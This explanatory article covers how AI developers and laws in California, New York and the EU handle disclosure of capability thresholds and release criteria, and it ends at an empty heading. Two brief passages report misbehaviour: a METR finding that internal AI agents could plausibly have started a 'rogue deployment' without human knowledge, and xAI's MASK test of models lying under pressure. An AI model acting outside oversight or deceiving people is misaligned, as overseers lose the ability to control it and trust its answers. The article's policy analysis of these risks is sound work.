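# Disclosure of evaluation thresholds and release criteria by AI developers

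## What thresholds and release criteria are, and how they came to be published

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most of the leading companies also have a safety framework, a document in which they promise in advance what they will do if a model has such an ability. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report that gives the test results and the safety decision.

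Disclosure here means how much of a developer's release decision outsiders can see. A developer could publish everything, including the exact test score that would delay a release. It could also publish a general description of the danger and keep the tests private, or show the details only to a government body. Outsiders want the details because they can't check a company's decision without them. The usual objections are that some details would help attackers or competitors, and that publishing a criterion encourages gaming, which means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose.

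### One biological risk, from threshold to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough for readers to follow most of how it handles the risk that someone with ordinary scientific training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. The example here is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer says it will act. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold called CB-1 for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers weapons that do not exist yet.

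Nobody can measure "significant help" directly without letting people try to build a weapon, so the developer needs stand-in tests. For Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes many such tests. Uplift trials compared how well people did with and without the model on the task of acquiring a bioweapon. Experts probed the model for dangerous help, and other tests covered virology problems and ways of evading the screening of DNA synthesis orders. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) mentions three automated tests in its public summary. Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe.

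An evaluation cut-off is the score on a named test that a developer takes as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Firms also call it an indicator or an alert threshold. An invented example is 80% on a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Anthropic's public account is less detailed here. The company reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Claude Opus 5.5 on the three tests, and the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5. Its summary doesn't give a score that would have established whether the model had reached the threshold. In its policy, Anthropic warns that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

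Anthropic nevertheless decided to "treat" Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1. A developer can treat a model this way without proof that it has reached the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, though it had not proved that it did.

A model that Anthropic treats as CB-1 must have a set of safeguards called ASL-3 protections. Safeguards are measures that limit a model's misuse, theft or unwanted behaviour. ASL-3 protections include automated filters that block requests for weapons help, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

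Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

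A release criterion is a condition on capability, safeguards or behaviour that a model must meet before a developer deploys it. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. The 2026 versions are looser. In them, Anthropic recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its product will not make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely, and says that it expects to meet this standard itself but cannot guarantee it. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the same filters as Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, but Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 to be much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop novel weapons.

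Each of these links can be public or secret independently of the others. Anthropic publishes the wording of the threshold without a cut-off. A developer can name a virology test but withhold its questions, or announce that it has filters without explaining how they work. Anthropic names the two people who decide, but sends internal criticism of their risk report to the board and the trust without promising to make it public. The first link, the threshold itself, can also be secret. In 2026 the United States government decided to keep secret the threshold it uses to designate a "covered frontier model", a model it selects for early review under Executive Order 14409.

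### How the kinds of threshold differ

Legislators often use a much simpler measure, the compute threshold. This is the amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which a law applies to a model or its developer. A government can publish this number without revealing anything about weapons. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples of such thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the American Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

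Compute measures the size of the training effort, which is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum, the firms' industry body, points out in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. A compute threshold would miss that model and send large, harmless ones to the evaluators. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

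At the opposite extreme, a developer or regulator could set a limit on the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum calls this a risk threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out what it would take for AI. For each route to an attack, they calculate expected annual harm as

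E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all routes. For cyberattacks they could fill in numbers, though many of these are their own illustrative guesses. For biology they found the evidence too thin to support any figure at all.

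Nobody could currently defend a specific number for a biological threshold written as an amount of harm. A capability threshold avoids this problem by describing what the model can do. The Forum presents it as a compromise because capability is tied more directly to danger than compute is and is easier to measure than risk. Capability thresholds are the most common type in safety frameworks.

A model's result against an evaluation cut-off is only evidence of whether it has reached a capability threshold, and that evidence can mislead. A model might do very well on virology questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. As a partial remedy, the UK government recommended in 2023 that developers set a lower "buffer" threshold, so that they act before a model reaches the level that worries them.

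Release criteria also depend on who gets the model and in what form. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's public interface. The factor is below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights, which let outsiders copy the trained model, retrain it and strip out its safety measures. The same capability may therefore be acceptable in one kind of release but not in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

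### Who might see what

A developer that decides against publishing something still has to decide who else should get it. The four possible audiences are the public, a regulator, an auditor or outside evaluator, and selected partners, such as other developers or business customers who build on the model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offers an early scheme for dividing information among them. Government authorities would get the complete version. Independent evaluators would get much of the same material, case by case. Other AI companies would get less, partly so that nobody gains a commercial advantage, and the public would get summaries. The paper also gives an example of splitting a single item, in which a developer might publish the summary results of a test for dangerous capabilities but hold back the detailed techniques that drew those capabilities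 out.

Redaction, the removal of part of a document before publication, lets one report serve several audiences. Anthropic publishes its periodic risk reports with redactions and commits to showing the full text to at least 200 employees.

What outsiders can conclude depends heavily on what information they can see. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* independently assessed Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached CB-2, but it had to rely on public evidence. In the spring of 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, carried out an investigation that readers of system cards could not repeat. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies use these models internally.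 It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

### How publication began

METR introduced the idea of a published safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Anthropic dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September 2023.

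The UK government's paper followed on 27 October, a few days before the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It listed possible practices and created no obligations. Its standard for thresholds was still demanding, in that developers should tie each one to specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. The government conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk. The paper was less demanding about publication and suggested only that thresholds "may be made public to allow for external scrutiny".

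Companies made a firmer promise on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them, and to explain how the company had chosen those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

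The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out. They made an exception for details that would raise risk or give away "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If they cannot share more detailed information publicly, they should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

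This exception is generous to the companies. It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both grounds for withholding information or only to commercial secrets. If it applies only to commercial secrets, any increase in risk would justify withholding information. The commitments are also voluntary and leave the company to do the weighing itself. However, companies are still supposed to share what they withhold from the public with someone outside the company.

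By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 |
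| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards and some form of oversight. Fewer make commitments about thresholds and testing that an outsider could use to check their conduct. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, and only seven companies say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. METR's table has no row for evaluation cut-offs, but METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks and that most of the others do not. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often use internal, proprietary tests, so it is hard for a third party to verify that a model has crossed a threshold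 even when the threshold is public.

As of October 2026, twelve is still the best available count of developers with published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also covers twelve, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists another six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had yet to publish one. The number may now be higher because California legally requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The documents also change quickly. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them since February 2026.

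A higher count would not mean much by itself. In a thought experiment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. According to the same assessment, vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept their word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits five of the largest developers with fuller frameworks, but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A company can thus publish a framework without giving outsiders enough information to check any of its release decisions. Which steps between threshold and release should be public, and who must see the ones that are not?

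## What the law requires developers to publish

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose some information about their thresholds. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to follow them.

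None of these laws requires a developer to publish the exact test score that would delay a release. They differ in how much else developers must disclose and in whether they must disclose it to the public or to a regulator. All of them use a compute threshold to define which models they cover, and those thresholds are public, unlike the secret threshold for federal review under Executive Order 14409.

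### California: a public framework and a report at release

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model", which the law defines as a broadly capable AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

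Most of the disclosure duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with a very large model but little revenue would not have to publish a safety framework.

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects. Besides thresholds, they include:

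- the safeguards that the developer applies in response to its risk assessments
- how it reviews those assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of model weights it has not released

These requirements cover only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose any thresholds they have for smaller harms.

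The second public document is a transparency report, due before or at release. For smaller frontier developers, it contains mainly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and summarise the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card. The statute requires the risk summaries only from large developers, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* presents them as a duty of every frontier developer.

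A developer must publish the report only when it makes a model available to a third party. A company that uses a powerful model only internally does not have to publish a report on it, but must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

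Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Violations include a developer's failure to publish a required document or follow its own framework.

### Does SB 53 require the evaluation cut-off?

The law covers thresholds in a single clause. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, the second of which is "defining and assessing thresholds" used to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

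The developer therefore has to describe an approach, but the clause doesn't mention a test, a score or a number. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a thin framework, which might say only that the developer sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks with advice from outside experts, and that it decides whether a model has reached them using automated tests and expert trials.

On a stricter reading, if a company decides by one score on one test, a framework that omits the score arguably fails to describe how the company assesses its threshold. The bill's history counts against this reading, because legislators considered much more demanding language and did not enact it.

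In early July 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures and safeguards, but it did not mention thresholds. In its analysis for a hearing that month, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that these descriptions might not be enough to show what the models could do. The committee cited two examples from a report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, which meant that a version in the next few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI had disclosed that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

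The committee concluded from these examples that thresholds show outsiders which risks a developer takes seriously and how it measures them. It also concluded that thresholds make a developer more accountable, because "outside experts can test models against those same thresholds" and check its reports.

The second lesson depends on outsiders knowing the cut-off. Google's alert threshold is an evaluation cut-off, and an expert who knew only that it existed could not rerun the test and confirm that Gemini had passed it. The committee's amendments partly met this need, but most of the relevant language is missing from the final law.

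| Subject | Committee amendments, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The thresholds themselves, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing them |
| Response | The actions it will take at each threshold | How it approaches applying safeguards after an assessment |
| Report at release | Whether the model reached a threshold, what the developer did about it, and its reasons for deploying | Summaries of the assessments, their results and other steps under the framework |
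| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | A report to the Attorney General | No equivalent |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |

Even the July wording did not mention scores, so a developer might have argued that a detailed description in words was enough. That argument would have been harder to make, though, because the developer had to disclose the thresholds themselves and how it would assess whether a model had reached them. The final law also covers fewer companies, since the July version had a lower revenue cutoff of $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum lists testing disclosure requirements among the things SB 53 leaves out.

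SB 53 requires a developer to describe publicly how it sets and applies its thresholds, but the developer can decide whether to include the cut-off. A court seems unlikely to read a duty to publish exact scores into the enacted clause.

### New York: more detail, and a regulator that can ask for more

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 for compute and $500 million for revenue, and the same contents for the transparency report. It applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

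New York's wording on thresholds is slightly stronger than California's. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten subjects. California's text has "approaches" instead of "handles" and omits "in detail".

The word "handles" suggests what a company actually does, so a regulator could argue that a framework is not detailed if it omits the score that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer would reply that it must detail how it defines and assesses thresholds, which it can do without giving the number. The developer probably has the better argument on the text alone, but nobody has tested the point because the law is not yet in force.

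New York can also change what developers must publish without passing a new law. The current law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, now called DIGIT, and allows it to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could conceivably use this power to require developers to disclose cut-offs, publicly or in a confidential filing. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the companies and models the law covers, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

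Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT, identifying themselves and their owners, before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list won't include their thresholds, but it will give outsiders an official record of many of the companies that must publish a framework. Until now, outsiders have had to rely on researchers' counts, such as METR's count of twelve. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks.

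New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

The original RAISE Act went further by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it. This wrote a release criterion into law, though a vague one. The amendment that rewrote the act removed the prohibition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

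The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, says the core transparency requirements remain "largely intact". That is fair, but the amendment removed New York's legal standard for whether a developer may release a model.

### The European Union: a full file for the regulator

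The EU AI Act covers more models than the California and New York laws. Its compute threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of theirs, and it has no revenue test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules for systemic risk but not under California's SB 53.

The European figure is also only a default. Regulators can consider other measures, including the size of the dataset, capability test results and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the numerical thresholds.

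A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 55 of the Act, it must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. SB 53 mostly regulates what developers say about the risks rather than how they manage them.

The Act itself has much weaker publication requirements than California's law. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, but doesn't require anyone to publish a safety framework or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

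The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills in the details. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the full Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined in 2025.

Signatories must produce two main documents. One is a framework that sets "systemic risk tiers" for each risk the developer identifies. These tiers are similar to the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. The developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one beyond what the model has already reached. In the framework, the developer must also justify the tiers and outline the safeguards each one requires.

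The other document is a Model Report for each model. It explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and gives the evidence, including evaluation results.

Signatories send both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They must provide the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it, and should normally provide the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market.

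The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a model counts as no less safe than one that has already been through the full process, its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

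The developer makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and readers who haven't seen the documents can't easily dispute it.

The EU Code sets stricter requirements for thresholds than SB 53 does, since each tier has to be measurable and justified, but developers report this information to a regulator. Like SB 53, the Code doesn't require every tier to have a single numerical cut-off. If a developer uses one, the AI Office should be able to find it in the evidence or ask for it, because Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand further documents and information.

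### One release in California and the EU

Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year, has signed the EU Code and has trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model to customers in California and the EU on the same day. It uses the invented cut-off from the earlier example, 80% on a set of virology questions, and the model scores 84%.

The European process starts long before release day. The model passed 10^25 operations a twentieth of the way through training, and the developer presumably knew from the start that it would. The developer should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing. By release day, the AI Office should have the full framework and, normally, the Model Report.

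What the developer owes the public on the day is different.

| Item | California, under SB 53 | EU, under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full document, apart from permitted redactions | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Basic facts about the model | Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | No equivalent list for the public |
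| Risk assessment | Summaries of the assessments and their results | A high-level summary from the Model Report, under the same condition |
| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | No separate duty to tell the public |
| Training content | Nothing under SB 53 | A summary, required by the Act |
| The 80% cut-off | Not required | Not required |

The Californian transparency report might state that biological tests gave the developer reason for concern and that it applied stronger safeguards. This could count as a summary of the result even if it omitted both the 80% threshold and the 84% score. A reader would know that the developer had made a decision but not how close it was. Given both figures, that reader might reasonably ask whether the model had barely crossed the threshold or whether the developer had set it too high.

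In Europe, the AI Office should have the 84% figure and the developer's reasons for thinking its safeguards are adequate. The public might see a high-level account of the same decision, or only the summary of training content. Someone in Europe could learn more from the documents the developer publishes for California than from anything the EU requires it to publish.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

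The developer in this example faces its largest legal risk in the EU. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $2 billion, this developer could be fined up to $60 million. A single violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.05% of that revenue.

There has been little enforcement so far. New York can't penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until 2027, although its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect.

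It is unclear whether California's Attorney General has taken any action under SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press article that compares the state laws, mentions no case, but it is a short article about New York's portal and might omit one even if it existed. No known ruling settles the meaning of "approaches", so its interpretation depends on the law's text and history.

### Is transparency enough without a standard?

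SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework but doesn't set a minimum for what the framework must achieve. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could comply with the law even if it set its biological threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, provided it described its approach honestly and followed it exactly.

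The committee thought that transparency meant little without a clear standard of accountability, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It proposed annual independent audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not include them. Illinois has since passed a law that includes compliance audits and takes effect in 2027. Such audits would catch a company that broke its own rules, but not one that followed weak rules.

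The working group also argued that a developer can disclose only what it knows, and that developers alone don't understand the risks of their models well enough. Even a framework that included everything the developer knew could therefore miss something important.

California's lawmakers had reason to avoid a fixed standard. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do. That evidence is still limited for biology. If a legislature had written a specific test score into law in 2025, the score might already be useless, since tests become outdated as models improve.

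Supporters of disclosure also expect it to improve companies' behaviour by itself. The working group argued that when companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, companies that fall short will stand out, creating a "race to the top". This is plausible, but it requires disclosures that readers can compare, and SB 53 lets one company publish a numerical cut-off while another publishes two paragraphs about expert judgement. Company frameworks scored low in the 2025 assessment, but that was before the law took effect, so the scores can't show whether the duty to publish has helped.

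The penalties may even encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The Attorney General can more easily prove a violation if the company promised to delay release when a model scores 80% on an evaluation than if it promised to weigh the evidence carefully, so a cautious lawyer would advise the second wording. There is no direct evidence that this has made frameworks vaguer, but the laws create that incentive, and neither sets a minimum level of precision.

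The EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and lets the Commission order them to restrict or withdraw a model. However, under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, each signatory first writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office then has to decide whether they are good enough.

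## Writing a threshold that outsiders can check

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers choose the wording of their own thresholds, and some wordings are much easier to check than others. The UK government's 2023 standard is a good test of the wording: different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. To reach the same answer as the company, an observer would need to know:

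- which test the company uses
- the cut-off on that test
- the elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance
- the decision rule, meaning how the company gets from a test result to a decision, including when the result is unclear
- who makes the decision

None of the large developers currently publishes all five for biological weapons.

### The same biological risk in different words

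Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in Tier 2 when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with SB 53 and to serve as the company's public summary under the EU Code.

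"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novices could do without the model. OpenAI sets this baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because the baseline would otherwise rise every year. Each new model would add only a little to what people already had, and a company could always argue that no single model gave significant help.

The baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also explains most of the vague terms in CB-2. A weapon has catastrophic potential if it could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The only such explanation for CB-1 is the example of an undergraduate degree.

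OpenAI describes its tiers as measurable, but they contain no numbers. It sets levels of test performance in advance that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but doesn't publish them. A model that stays below those levels has probably not reached the tier. If a model exceeds them, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". The EU's AI Office may know the levels, since signatories of the Code must send it their full frameworks.

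xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to take a different approach. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) published a numerical limit on how often a model could answer dangerous biology and chemistry questions. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no such limit.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices, compared with 2021 tools | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries | Risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with no level given |
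| Test | Not named in advance | Not named | An internal set of queries | Not named |
| Cut-off | None | Set in advance but unpublished | Less than 1 in 20 | None |
| Elicitation | No method given | No method given, but results count as a lower bound on ability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Decision rule | The company's judgement, explained in its risk reports | "Holistic judgment" | Below the limit, with no rule for sampling error | "Overall judgment" |
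| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Unnamed "risk owners" manage risks | Unnamed "risk owners" manage risks |

xAI (2026) now refers to "risk tiers" that it reviews before accepting a risk, but doesn't set them out. The sentence that mentions them is word for word the same as one in OpenAI's framework, where the tiers do follow a page later. A reader of xAI's document learns that the company has thresholds and will judge whether a model has reached them, and almost nothing else about them.

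METR counts Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but does not single them out as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. At least one of them, Google, does have evaluation cut-offs, such as the alert threshold for cyberattacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separates monitoring of "leading indicators" from a deeper assessment of capability. Its capability thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy and loss of control, among other risks. With a two-stage process like this, outsiders can check both the result that triggers the deeper assessment and the finding of that assessment.

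The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites Meta's February 2025 approach as an example of an outcome-based threshold. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The scenarios make the threshold more concrete, but a developer could argue that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything if a rival's model would give an attacker the same help.

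### xAI's two numbers

The December 2025 framework is still worth studying because xAI committed to figures that most of its competitors avoided. The framework had two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which were also in the August 2025 version.

To test for misuse, xAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built a set of harmless and restricted queries about biology and chemistry. A deployed system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries.

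For loss of control, xAI used MASK, a public test of honesty. Testers ask a model a question neutrally, ask again while pressuring it to lie, and compare the two responses. xAI required the model's dishonesty rate to be below 50%.

Both numbers are release criteria that measure how a model behaves, not whether it has a dangerous capability. xAI named capability tests in the same document, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory skills, and BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. It set no cut-off for any of them. The limit of 1 in 20 therefore applied equally to a model that knew little virology and to one that knew more than most virologists, even though a correct answer to a restricted query is far more dangerous than a wrong one.

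The misuse criterion also left out much of what an outsider would need to check it. xAI didn't say how many queries the set contained, or whether testers would try to trick the model into answering. Since the query set was internal, outsiders couldn't rerun the test without xAI's help. MASK is easier to check because it is public.

xAI said twice in December that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Six months later it had instead dropped both of the ones it had. It still makes evaluations a precondition for public release, so a model has to be tested, but no published result would now count as a failure.

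### What a number gains

A numerical criterion lets readers notice when a company departs from it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, identifies such a departure with Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The post points out that the criterion made no exception for coding models, and that xAI hadn't reported whether the model met the misuse criterion. Under the June 2026 wording, the critic would have had no definite criterion to hold xAI to.

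Precise promises also help a company check itself. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It could not have identified that delay if it had only promised to test regularly. Anthropic also found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right.

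The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies without preset thresholds may decide on safety measures ad hoc, after they know what the model can do and how much they want to release it. A threshold in words can help prevent this, but a number leaves less to reinterpret afterwards.

### What a number can miss

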